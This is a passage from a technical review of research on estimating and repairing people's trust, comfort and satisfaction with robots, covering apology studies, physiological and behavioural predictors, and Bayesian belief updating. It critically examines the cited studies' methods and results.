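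The evidence from people does not clearly favour either. When Chen and colleagues ran the table-clearing task with a robot that always succeeded, the same success raised trust more when it came early, most clearly for the can and the glass in the version with a real arm. They attribute this to the primacy effect, a tendency to give a performer more credit for early successes. Part of the difference may simply arise because trust was lower at the start, and on their fitted lines a success raises low trust more than high trust. Each group with the real arm also had only ten people.

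Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than late ones. The Beta model explains why an early failure causes a larger immediate drop, since the totals are still small at the start, but it doesn't explain a lasting difference between people who have seen the same number of failures.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied how people respond when a robot keeps failing. Fifty-four people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to close its gripper fully and carried on as if it held the piece. Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after a faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. The later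 failures made little further difference, though the faultless puzzles in between may have helped trust recover.

The robot repeated the same mistake with 18 of the participants and made a different one each time with the other 36. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind than after a repeat of the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people attribute a repeated fault to one broken part but see varied faults as a sign that the whole robot is bad.

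Their other result is a problem for any model that represents trust as a single number. The severity of the previous failure affected trust after the current one, even when the analysis controlled for people's trust in the robot before the current failure. If trust summed up everything relevant about the past, the earlier failure should have had no further effect. Noise in the ratings could explain some of this, because controlling for a noisy rating only partly controls for a person's true trust.

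The findings conflict on how a robot should order its work when it has the choice. A strong start may build trust, but under the satisfaction model a strong finish is better.

### Repair after a failure

A robot can also say something after it fails. Researchers have mainly studied apologies, explanations, promises and denials. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reviews this work, finds mixed results and lists possible reasons, including the timing of the message, the kind and severity of the failure, and how many failures came before.

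To include such messages in a transition model, the robot needs to know how each one changes the probabilities. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated this from an online experiment about a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, a participant either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it by hand, and also had a counting task to do. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time when it worked alone, and after each failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The model has only two levels of trust, high and low, which the researchers inferred from the choices of 16 people:

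| Event | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot fails and explains briefly | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot fails and explains at length | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Robot fails, apologises and promises to improve | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Robot fails and denies the mistake | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person steers by hand | 0.14 | 0 |

Denial kept high trust intact most often but never restored low trust. The long explanation, which also described how staff were fixing the fault, restored low trust one time in ten, and a single success restored it one time in five. Steering by hand never restored it, so trust has no chance to recover while a person is not using the robot.

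The differences between the messages are based on few cases. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot every time, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times for each kind of message. Every failure came with a message, so there is no estimate for a robot that stays silent after failing.

High trust was also not clearly a good thing in this experiment. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. Sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, while steering by hand earned 30. People with high trust sent the robot on at least nine rounds out of ten. Steering took effort that the score did not count, but a message that kept trust high also kept people making the lower-scoring choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against the robot denying blame when it was at fault.

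Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology with a physical robot. Thirty people worked with a four-legged machine that had a small screen for a face. It fetched foam bricks for a wall and, in another task, counted the bricks left in storage. After a success it showed a happy face. After a failure it showed a sad one, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust on a 100-point scale went as follows:

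| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

In the fetching task, trust had started at 65.3, so the failure lowered it by more than the success had raised it. The apology brought ratings of the robot's warmth and communication back to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence only to the low 60s. Ninety per cent of participants would give the robot another chance after one failure, but only 63 per cent would after two.

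Everyone in this study received the apology, so it cannot show how much of the recovery the apology caused. Trust might have risen anyway once the annoyance had passed, or because people were answering the same questions again. The study also can't separate the effect of the apology's words from the effect of the robot's face.

A comparison group makes Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, more informative on this point. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot partner that refused to help halfway through because it was leading someone out of the building. Half of them saw only the message "I'm busy", and the other half saw the reason. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. At intervals the game asked how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10:

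| Message | Before refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial loss of trust, but people who received it regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. Some of the recovery therefore came from working with a helpful robot again, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the apology in an apology study without a comparison group. The advantage of explaining also depends on the measure. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and 5.8 with it.

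If the in-game ratings are right, a single trust number is not enough to predict how trust recovers after a refusal. The two groups had similar trust just after the refusal and saw the same events from then on, so a model that tracked only trust would predict nearly the same recovery for both. For the model to predict the difference, its hidden state would also have to include why the person thinks the robot refused, for example whether the robot seems to care about the team's goals.

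The robot's reply also has to suit the failure. In the tangram study, Tabatabaei and colleagues varied whether the robot ignored its mistake, admitted that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake and fixed it if there was something to fix. After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more when it made either kind of admission than when it ignored the mistake, and the vague admission did not do significantly worse than the full one. After the robot froze, neither admission helped. People may have assumed it was thinking, in which case an admission would only tell them that something had gone wrong.

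Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it had said nothing. One would expect this if a promise raises the reference point, so that the next failure falls further below it.

### Comfort, speed and distance

Comfort depends less on whether the robot succeeds and more on how it moves. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had a humanoid robot pass walking people at nine different distances. Comfort rose with distance along an upside-down bell curve, which can be written as

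comfort = c − k·exp(−d² / 2w²)

where d is the passing distance, c is the comfort far from the robot, k is the amount lost at zero distance, and w is how far the discomfort reaches. Extra room makes a large difference at moderate distances and almost none once the robot is far away. A second experiment with an industrial robot gave the same kind of curve. It also showed that people were less comfortable when the robot moved faster, and less comfortable when it overtook them than when it passed them. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of robot navigation, notes that different settings of the curve fit each combination of speed and manoeuvre, so a planner can look up the expected comfort of a path before the robot takes it.

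That estimate is incomplete for two reasons. People moved further away when the robot started closer to them, so the actual distance is not always the one the planner chose. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) also points out that comfort depends on timing as well as distance, and that many designers still use personal-space zones measured between people, which differ from those between people and robots.

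A robot that slows down to put someone at ease may look less capable. In a manufacturing experiment reported in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people rated a robot that slowed while avoiding them as more hesitant, weaker and less smooth. The distance it kept had no strong effect on most of these ratings. A model that represents the person's state as a single number would have to combine any gain in comfort with the loss in perceived capability.

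These studies relate comfort to a movement at one moment and don't show how much of that comfort carries over to the next encounter. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer found that people became less uneasy over a series of handovers, but in *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) people felt no safer after repeated exposure to a robot than they had at first. Until researchers know when people get used to a robot, relying on this in a planner risks crowding people who remain uneasy.

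## What movement, faces and body signals reveal

People who work with a robot give it implicit feedback when they step back, glance at its gripper, frown, sweat or slow down, mostly without meaning to tell it anything. Unlike a questionnaire, implicit feedback does not interrupt the work, and a robot with the right sensors can collect it continuously. To use a reaction as a cue, the robot needs an observation model that links the reaction to the person's hidden state. No theory specifies how often a distrustful person blinks, so researchers learn these links from recorded examples.

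### From a signal to an estimate

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. Researchers record signals while a person works with a robot, such as positions from a camera, gaze from special glasses or heart rate from a wristband.
2. They cut the recording into windows of a few seconds and summarise each window, for example by the average heart rate and how much it varied.
3. They label each window with what the person reported at about that time, usually on a questionnaire.
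4. They train a predictor, a program that learns from the labelled windows which label to give a new one.
5. They test the predictor on windows that they kept out of the training.

It also matters whose data researchers hold out for testing. One person's resting heart rate may be 60 beats per minute and another's 85, and some people smile when they are nervous. A predictor trained on an hour of someone's data can learn these differences, but a robot in a hospital corridor mostly encounters people who weren't in its training data. In leave-one-person-out testing, researchers train the predictor on all participants but one, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant.

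A predictor of this kind estimates the person's state from a cue, whereas an observation model gives the probability of the cue in each state. A robot can use the predictor in an observation model by treating the predictor's output as a cue. This requires knowing how often the predictor reports unease when the person is uneasy and how often it does so when the person is fine.

The approach began with trust between people. Lee, Knox and colleagues, in *Computationally Modeling Interpersonal Trust*, used nonverbal cues to predict how much someone trusted a new human partner, and did so more accurately than human judges. Including the order of the cues improved the predictions further. Alzahrani and Ahmad, in *Multi-Contextual Analysis for Physiological Behaviour for Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, list several later models that used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and the skin's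 electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Akash and colleagues combined the two signals and classified trust correctly 70 per cent of the time with a general model and 79 per cent with a customised one. An EEG model by Xu and colleagues reached 62 per cent, and Hald and colleagues found no significant difference in skin conductance between their test conditions.

### Sixty people and a virtual guide

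Zhang and colleagues designed their virtual-reality study to test how well a robot could predict people's ratings of it. The journal version, *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, appeared in 2025, and the data set is called SEAN TOGETHER. Sixty people, most of them students, wore a headset and followed a simulated robot through a busy warehouse to a destination they did not know in advance. The robot drove efficiently for 40 seconds, spun or went the wrong way for 20, and then drove well again. The scene froze 4 seconds before each switch and 8 seconds after it, and each time the person rated the robot from 1 to 5 on competence, surprise and clear intent.

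This produced just under 3,000 examples. Diehl and colleagues note that the collection took months and that the dataset is large for human-robot interaction but small for machine learning.

Each example pairs the ratings with data from the eight seconds before them. The facial data contain 73 measurements of the eyes and mouth. The movement data contain the positions and headings of the robot, the follower and any pedestrians within 7.2 metres, along with the destination, nearby obstacles and the follower's gaze direction.

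To see how hard the task was, Zhang and colleagues first gave it to people. They took two clips from each participant, 120 in all, and asked 100 online annotators to guess the ratings, paying a small bonus for each correct guess. Depending on the condition, the annotators saw an animated copy of the follower's face, a moving map of the scene, or both. They then tested several kinds of model on the same clips. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, generally did best.

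They scored the guesses with a measure called F1. Take the rating "incompetent". Precision is the share of the clips a model calls incompetent that the followers also rated that way. Recall is the share of the clips the followers rated incompetent that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1. A model that flags every clip as bad has perfect recall, but if bad clips are rare, its precision is low and so is its F1. With five possible ratings, researchers usually compute an F1 for each rating and average them. Random guessing scored between 0.17 and 0.21 on these clips.

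| Rating | Who guessed | Face only | Movement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Annotators | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Competence | Random forest | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Surprise | Annotators | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Surprise | Random forest | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Clear intent | Annotators | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Clear intent | Random forest | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Annotators who saw only the face did no better than random guessing. The forest model got some information from faces, mainly about surprise and intent, but movement was usually more informative. Adding the face to the movement data lowered the model's score on two of the three ratings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the headset and the animated face may have lost subtle expressions, which may partly explain these results.

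In every comparison, at least one kind of model had a higher F1 than the annotators. With both kinds of data, the forest's estimates of competence were off by 0.82 points on average, compared with 0.99 for the annotators. The models had an advantage, though, because their training data included other clips of the same 60 people.

The forest and people also made different mistakes. In most clips where the forest did better, the robot kept doing one thing with small interruptions, such as driving to the goal but swerving around a pedestrian. People did better mainly when the robot changed its behaviour during the clip or the follower did something unusual, such as getting in the robot's way.

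Zhang and colleagues then ran a leave-one-person-out test. The mean F1 across competence, surprise and intent was 0.25, only a little above the scores for random guessing on the 120 clips. When they grouped the five-point ratings into two classes, such as low (1 or 2) and medium to high (3 to 5) for competence, the mean rose to 0.62. The annotators' guesses, grouped the same way, scored 0.69 for competence, 0.64 for surprise and 0.69 for intent. The comparison is rough because the annotators' scores come from the smaller set of 120 clips, but it gives no reason to think that a model is better than a human observer at telling whether a stranger thinks the robot is doing badly.

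### What a score of 0.62 means in use

Suppose a robot's predictor of dissatisfaction has a precision and a recall of 0.62, and a person is unhappy with the robot in 50 out of 100 clips. The robot flags 50 clips, 31 correctly and 19 wrongly, and misses 19 in which the person was unhappy. If it apologised every time it flagged a clip, more than a third of its apologies would make no sense to the person.

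Each alarm is weak evidence. It occurs in 62 per cent of the bad clips and 38 per cent of the good ones, so a robot that starts from even odds ends up only 62 per cent sure that something is wrong. In the Tiger problem, listening once makes the agent 85 per cent sure where the tiger is. The robot would need four alarms in a row to become that sure, even if the predictor's errors were independent, and they probably aren't when all four alarms concern the same person in the same corridor.

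False alarms are a bigger problem for a robot that works well. The virtual guide performed poorly about a third of the time, far more than anyone would tolerate in a real robot. If a robot performed poorly in only 10 clips out of 100, the same predictor would catch about 6 of them and raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a robot predicts low satisfaction, it could ask the person whether something is wrong. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary question, but 34 such questions in 100 clips would be tiresome.

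They also tried the method on a real robot in two indoor spaces at Yale University, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow it for a short distance. The robot behaved in the same three ways as the virtual one and stopped at intervals so the followers could answer the same questions on a mobile device. This yielded 235 examples. The researchers used only the movement data, because the robot's cameras often had no clear view of the follower's face.

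With two classes and testing on people outside the training data, the scores were as follows:

| Rating | Trained and tested in VR | Trained in VR, tested on campus | Trained and tested on campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Clear intent | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The model trained only on virtual reality data did almost as well on campus as the model trained on campus data. This is useful because failures are safer and cheaper to stage in a simulator. But each person on campus contributed only about five examples, and the scores varied widely between followers, with standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.41. The two campus columns differ by much less than that.

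### The robot's motion and the person's reaction

Diehl and colleagues got good results from the same data using much less information. They built a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each. A person's impression of the robot depends on four facts about the robot's motion: the initial angle between its heading and the goal, whether it then turned towards or away from the goal, how much it turned in total, and whether it got closer. They used no facial data, and the follower's movement appears in the network only as an effect of the impression.

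In a leave-one-person-out test, the network scored 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intent. A random forest using movement and facial data scored 0.73 and 0.71. These scores don't show an improvement on 0.62, because Diehl and colleagues counted the neutral rating of 3 as low, while Zhang and colleagues counted it as high.

The network predicts the impression a robot will make by moving in a certain way. In the POMDP, this prediction belongs in the transition model, because it runs from the robot's action to the person's state and needs no cue from the person. Much of the success of movement data in the original study may also come from information about the robot's actions. A robot that drives away from the destination looks incompetent to nearly everyone, and the predictor can detect where the robot is going without any data about the follower.

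Predicting ratings from the robot's motion has two drawbacks. First, the data include the true destination, which a lost robot does not have. Its own estimate would put it on course, so it would predict a good rating. Second, the prediction describes a typical person, and the person present may disagree. Diehl and colleagues showed 40 online viewers ten clips for which the network had wrongly predicted a low competence rating, and asked how competent the follower had probably found the robot. The average answer was 2.69 out of 5, below the midpoint. This suggests that at least some of the errors came from followers who rated the robot more generously than most people would. To recognise such a person, the robot needs cues from the person as well as a record of its own movements.

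### Skin, pulse and gaze

Sensors on the body supply such cues. Green and Iqbal (2025) reached an accuracy of 97.5 per cent in *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust*.

Thirty people supervised a robot arm that stacked wooden-block "ingredients" into four sandwiches. They had to report any errors while solving word-search puzzles, and they believed that a five-dollar bonus depended on both tasks. The robot made every sandwich correctly for half of them, but for the other half it spoiled the last two by dropping an ingredient into a storage bin. A wristband measured skin conductance, skin temperature and blood volume pulse (the change in blood flow with each heartbeat). Glasses tracked where people looked, and a camera recorded 17 kinds of facial movement. After each sandwich, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

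Each sandwich took about four minutes. Green and Iqbal cut this time into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 10 seconds, and gave all of them the same trust rating. They compared six learning methods. The best was Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest. Its results look very different from those of logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted evidence:

| Signals | Extra Trees | Logistic regression |
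|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Facial movements | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| Skin temperature | 64.1% | 52.6% |
| Skin conductance | 67.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaze | 72.8% | 57.1% |
| Pulse, temperature, conductance and gaze | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| All five | 75.0% | 57.5% |

The 97.5 per cent figure comes from ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The result depends on how they divide the data. Green and Iqbal describe ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, with no rule that keeps one person's windows in the same part.

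Without such a rule, the test is much easier than it looks. A four-minute task yields about 22 windows, so the study has roughly 2,600 windows but only 120 trust ratings. Neighbouring windows share 20 of their 30 seconds and have the same label. If the researchers divided the windows at random, about 99 per cent of the test windows had a close neighbour in the training data.

A predictor could therefore score well without learning anything about trust. Skin temperature and the general level of skin conductance both change slowly, so a particular combination of the two may identify one person during one sandwich. If that person gave the robot a 4, the predictor can output 4 just by recognising the combination. This would explain why Extra Trees, which can divide the data into many small regions, did so well where logistic regression failed, and why temperature and conductance were enough for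 92.5 per cent.

The model has no earlier data from a new person to draw on, so the 97.5 per cent figure is very weak evidence of its accuracy for people it has not seen. That accuracy might still be respectable. Leave-one-person-out testing on the same data, in which the model is tested on each person after training on all the others, would measure it.

Even with a better test, a single rating for four minutes would limit what a predictor could learn, because the windows of data from before the robot dropped the ingredient have the same label as those from after. A model trained on these labels could at best estimate trust for a whole sandwich, but Green and Iqbal want a model that works in real time.

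The result for gaze alone is easier to believe because it has a plausible explanation. Someone who trusts the robot can watch it less and spend more time on the word search. But someone who badly wants to finish the puzzle will also watch the robot less, whatever they think of it.

### Adding the state of the work

*PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combined body signals with a measure of how well the job was going. Thirty people took turns with an autonomous robot to stack ten blocks, using a keyboard to steer their own robot arm. They saw the blocks directly in the easy version, only through camera images in the medium version, and only through upside-down camera images in the hard version. Sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, skin conductance and tension in the shoulder muscles. Participants answered Muir's trust questions after every block, so the labels follow changes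 in trust much more closely than one rating for the whole task would.

The measure of performance is the risk that the tower will fall. Each new block adds

S = |x_e − x_s| · l

where x_e is the horizontal position of the block's centre, x_s is that of the block or blocks supporting it, and l is the layer. Blocks in the bottom layer add nothing. Older blocks count for less, so the risk after n blocks is

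F_n = S_n + 0.8·S_(n−1) + 0.8²·S_(n−2) + …

For instance, a block placed one centimetre off centre in the third layer adds 3 to the risk immediately and 2.4 once the next block is in place.

When trust was divided into three levels, the predictor was right 73.1 per cent of the time from performance alone, 78.5 per cent from body signals alone and 81.1 per cent from both. With all seven levels of the questionnaire, it was still right 74.3 per cent of the time from both. The robot can observe performance with a camera, so predicting three levels of trust from performance alone requires no sensors on the person's body, but adding them raises accuracy by eight percentage points.

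Those eight points may not come from trust. People trusted the robot least in the easy version and most in the hard one, perhaps because those who could barely steer the arm were glad to have a robot that could. Their mental workload also rose with difficulty. A predictor that detected only effort would therefore have done fairly well in this experiment, but it would fail in any job where people work hard alongside a robot they distrust. Guo and colleagues also do not describe testing the predictor on people whose data was left out of training.

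### How people move beside an industrial arm

In many workplaces, cameras or motion sensors are more practical than electrodes. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that they believed was a hazardous chemical. The arm varied how long it took (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person (52 to 65 centimetres) and how high it poured from. After each new movement, participants said whether they preferred it to the best one so far, based on how well it promoted their trust.

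The predictor inferred this preference from changes in both partners' behaviour. For the person, it used attention to the task, reaction time, head movement and how closely hand speed matched the speed of the robot arm. For the robot, it used how smooth and how curved the path was. The best version was right 84 per cent of the time.

This figure rests on only 210 real examples, 15 comparisons from each person. Campagna and colleagues added 630 synthetic examples, drawn from bell curves fitted to the real data, and gave each the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe this as part of preparing the data, before they divided it for training and testing. If so, most of the test cases were synthetic, and a predictor could recover their labels just by finding similar examples. They balanced the two answers across the test parts but did not separate the data by person,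 so the same person's comparisons could appear in both training and testing.

Their labels also record only which of two movements a person prefers. This is narrower than trust, since someone may prefer the slower movement while trusting neither. A preference may be enough for a robot to choose its next movement, but to predict whether the person will let it carry the wine glass, the robot needs an estimate of how much they trust it.

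### From one setting to another

If a cue meant the same thing everywhere, a predictor trained in one job would work in the next. Alzahrani and Ahmad tested this with a card game in which players may lie about the cards they discard. In the competitive version, 43 people played against a small humanoid robot and had to decide whether to believe it. In the collaborative version, the robot advised 41 people on whether to believe someone else. If a player accepted the robot's statement or followed its advice, this counted as trust. (Strictly speaking, it is reliance.)

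The average heart rates, in beats per minute, point in opposite directions:

| Version | When trusting | When distrusting |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 104.6 | 93.0 |
| Collaborative | 102.0 | 111.9 |

A robot that had learned from the first game that a slow heart means distrust would draw the wrong conclusion in the second, where the pattern was reversed, but the reversal may be an error in the data. In the competitive game, skin temperature averaged 25.2 degrees during distrust, with a standard deviation of 8.75, compared with 28.3 degrees and 1.3 during trust. Skin temperature does not vary that much among people sitting indoors. Zeros in about 11 per cent of the distrust entries, perhaps from sessions in which a player never distrusted the robot, would produce almost exactly the reported averages and standard deviations for both temperature and heart rate. If they were removed, the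 difference in heart rate in that game would disappear. A predictor could also have learned to recognise distrust by the zeros.

The collaborative data show no such pattern, and the difference of ten beats in that game was statistically significant. None of the other five signals differed significantly between trust and distrust, but several differed far more between the two games. The average blink count was about 1.5 in the competitive game and about 9 in the collaborative one, whether or not the player trusted the robot. If a predictor were trained on only one game, almost everything about the other would differ from its training data.

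Within each game, the best predictor was right in 68 or 69 per cent of cases. Alzahrani and Ahmad then trained a decision tree on the competitive data and adapted it in stages to the collaborative data, giving more weight to competitive examples that resembled the collaborative ones. Its accuracy on the collaborative game rose from 64 to 89 per cent. This suggests that old data can help in a new setting, but the tree still needed labelled examples from that setting, so a robot moved to a new task would have to collect some first.

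### Asking a language model

None of the predictors described so far estimated satisfaction. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, tried to estimate it from conversation. They took transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot in Swedish, translated them into English, and gave them to five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model took the robot's role and rated statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". The researchers then compared its answers with the person's own:

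| What the person had rated | Correlation with the models' ratings |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Comfort | −0.44 to −0.67 |

The best result for satisfaction is encouraging, but with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. A much simpler program that only scores how positive the words are reached 0.56 for satisfaction and 0.67 for enjoyment, so the language models may have picked up little more than the tone of the conversation.

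The models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who felt less comfortable. Comfort here means the reverse of how strange it felt to talk to the robot. Seven people found the conversation both very enjoyable and very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. Many of these people talked with curiosity about how new it was to speak to a robot, which the models interpreted as enthusiasm. The models' ratings were highly consistent when they rated the same transcript again, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake.

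Lockwood and colleagues tried to fix this by adding emotion labels or pictures of faces to the transcripts, but neither helped. The emotion labels came from another language model and the faces were artificial, so real faces might still help. They also report the same reversal in invented conversations that ranged from happy to hostile. This is weaker support, because anyone would expect a conversation to seem less strange as it becomes friendlier.

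In a small live trial, four members of the laboratory talked to a humanoid robot that had a camera and ran one of the language models. Each person and the model rated the conversation after every turn. One person drifted into a discussion of souls and consciousness, and their rating of strangeness rose from 2 to 5 over four turns while the model's stayed at 2. When another person said they didn't want to talk any more, the model immediately lowered its rating of their enjoyment from 4 to 2 and raised its rating of strangeness from 1 to 3.

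All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at inferring feelings that people only hint at. But even an excellent model can't detect a person's unease from a transcript if nothing they say reflects it.

Models that can also process images could in principle use posture and gaze. *HRIBench* (2025) tested whether they recognise such cues. It contains 200 questions in each of five areas of perception, including nonverbal cues. For that area, two of the researchers acted out cues such as gestures, pointing and glances, directed either at a robot or at another person. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then leading models, made basic visual mistakes. Even if a robot recognises that someone is looking at it, it still has to work out why.

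### One cue, several causes

Zhang and colleagues explain that cues are harder to read when people move around than when they sit at a desk. Their example is a person who looks down while following a robot, perhaps to watch its wheels or to check the floor for obstacles. The surroundings also keep changing, and a frown at a passing pedestrian looks the same as a frown at the robot.

Body signals are also ambiguous. Stress can raise the heart rate, change skin temperature and make people sweat, and some robots adjust their speed in response to these possible signs of discomfort. But lifting a heavy part or working to a deadline also raises the heart rate. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that such signals often reflect stress or arousal, and that no single one is a perfectly reliable sign of trust.

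A robot can allow for physical effort if its observation model includes the task. As an invented example, suppose that a person is uneasy 30 per cent of the time, and that their heart speeds up in 80 per cent of those moments. When they are calm, it speeds up in 20 per cent of moments if they are standing still and 70 per cent if they are carrying a heavy box. If the robot detects a faster heartbeat in someone standing still, the probability that they are uneasy rises from 30 to 63 per cent. If the person is carrying a box, it rises only to 33 per cent, because the box already explains the faster heartbeat. A robot that ignored the box would slow down for people who were only working hard.

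People also differ in ways that the task does not explain. Campagna and colleagues calculated how each cue affected their model's predictions for individual participants. More attention to the task pointed to a preference for the new movement in one person, while less attention did in another. Both make sense, since people may focus on their work either because the robot doesn't worry them or because it does.

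Before collecting data, researchers may not know whether a cue indicates satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Some earlier studies linked a lot of movement to discomfort, while others found that people who lacked confidence in a robot froze until it had finished. In the pouring task, more head movement was associated with a preference for the new trajectory. A robot programmed to treat stepping away as fear would have misread many of these participants.

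Personal data can resolve some of this. Green and Iqbal had each participant sit still for four minutes before the task, then subtracted each body signal's average over that period from its later readings. This corrects for a naturally fast heart or warm skin, but not for one person sweating when annoyed and another when amused. To learn these differences, the robot needs examples of the same person in different states, along with reports of what they felt.

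A robot could also look for behaviour with fewer possible causes. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* suggests observing whether the person double-checks the robot's work. A person's pulse may rise for reasons unrelated to the robot, but someone who walks over to inspect a joint the robot has just tightened is reacting to the robot's work.

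## Inferring the state from a person's choices

Each time the table-clearing robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it carry on or takes the object away. The robot can observe this choice without any sensors on the person's body. To estimate the person's trust from these choices, the robot needs a rule for how likely each choice is at each level of trust and a way to update its belief about that level.

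### The Bayes filter

The standard way to update a belief about a changing state is the Bayes filter, which alternates between two steps. In the predict step, the robot works out how its last action has probably changed the person:

bel⁻(p′) = Σ P(p′ | p, a, e, o) · bel(p)

Here bel(p) is the probability the robot assigned to the person's internal state p before it acted. P(p′ | p, a, e, o) is the transition model, the probability that the person moves from p to p′ when the robot takes action a in task state e and then observes o, such as a dropped can. The robot sums (Σ) the products of these two probabilities over every state p the person might have been in. The result, bel⁻(p′), is the robot's belief after the action but before any new cue.

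In the correct step, the robot takes account of a new cue, c:

bel(p′) = P(c | p′, a′, e′) · bel⁻(p′) / N

The observation model gives P(c | p′, a′, e′), the probability that a person in state p′ shows cue c while the robot takes its new action a′ in the new task state e′. N is the sum of P(c | p′, a′, e′) · bel⁻(p′) over all states p′, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A state gains probability if the cue is more likely in that state than it is on average. The next predict step uses the corrected belief.

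### What one choice reveals

For the observation model at the table, Chen and colleagues assumed that people compare the expected score of letting the robot act with 0, the score for stepping in, but do not always pick the better option:

P(stay put) = S(b·r_s + (1 − b)·r_f)

In this rule, b is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object, r_s is the reward for a success and r_f is the reward for a failure. S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 for large positive x and 0 for large negative x. b rises with trust, T, according to b = S(γT + η). Each kind of object has its own γ and η, so a person can be more confident that the robot will succeed with the bottle than with the glass.

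A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose that trust is either low or high, that b is 0.6 when trust is low and 0.9 when it is high, and that the robot starts with even odds:

| Object | P(stay put), low trust | P(stay put), high trust | P(high trust) if the person stays put | P(high trust) if the person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
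| Fish can | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Wine glass | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

A person with low trust expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 points from the robot's attempt at the can, and so stays put with probability S(−0.4) = 0.40. A person with high trust expects 1.4 points and stays put with probability S(1.4) = 0.80. If the person stays put, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to 0.80 × 0.5 / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.67.

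Now suppose the robot succeeds with the can, and a success moves a person from low trust to high with probability 0.2 and never lowers trust. The predict step raises the probability of high trust from 0.67 to 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.73. The probability rises here because the success may have changed the person's trust, whereas it rose earlier because the person's staying put was evidence of the trust they already had. If the person then also lets the robot take the glass, the probability rises to 0.94.

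A choice reveals the most about trust when people with different levels of trust would choose differently. Letting the robot take a bottle reveals almost nothing, because people at both levels of trust would probably allow it. Something must be at stake for a choice to reveal trust, but the stakes can also be too high. If the penalty for breaking the glass were 100 points instead of 9, nearly everyone at both levels would step in, so an intervention would barely change the odds of high versus low trust.

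### How well the rule fits

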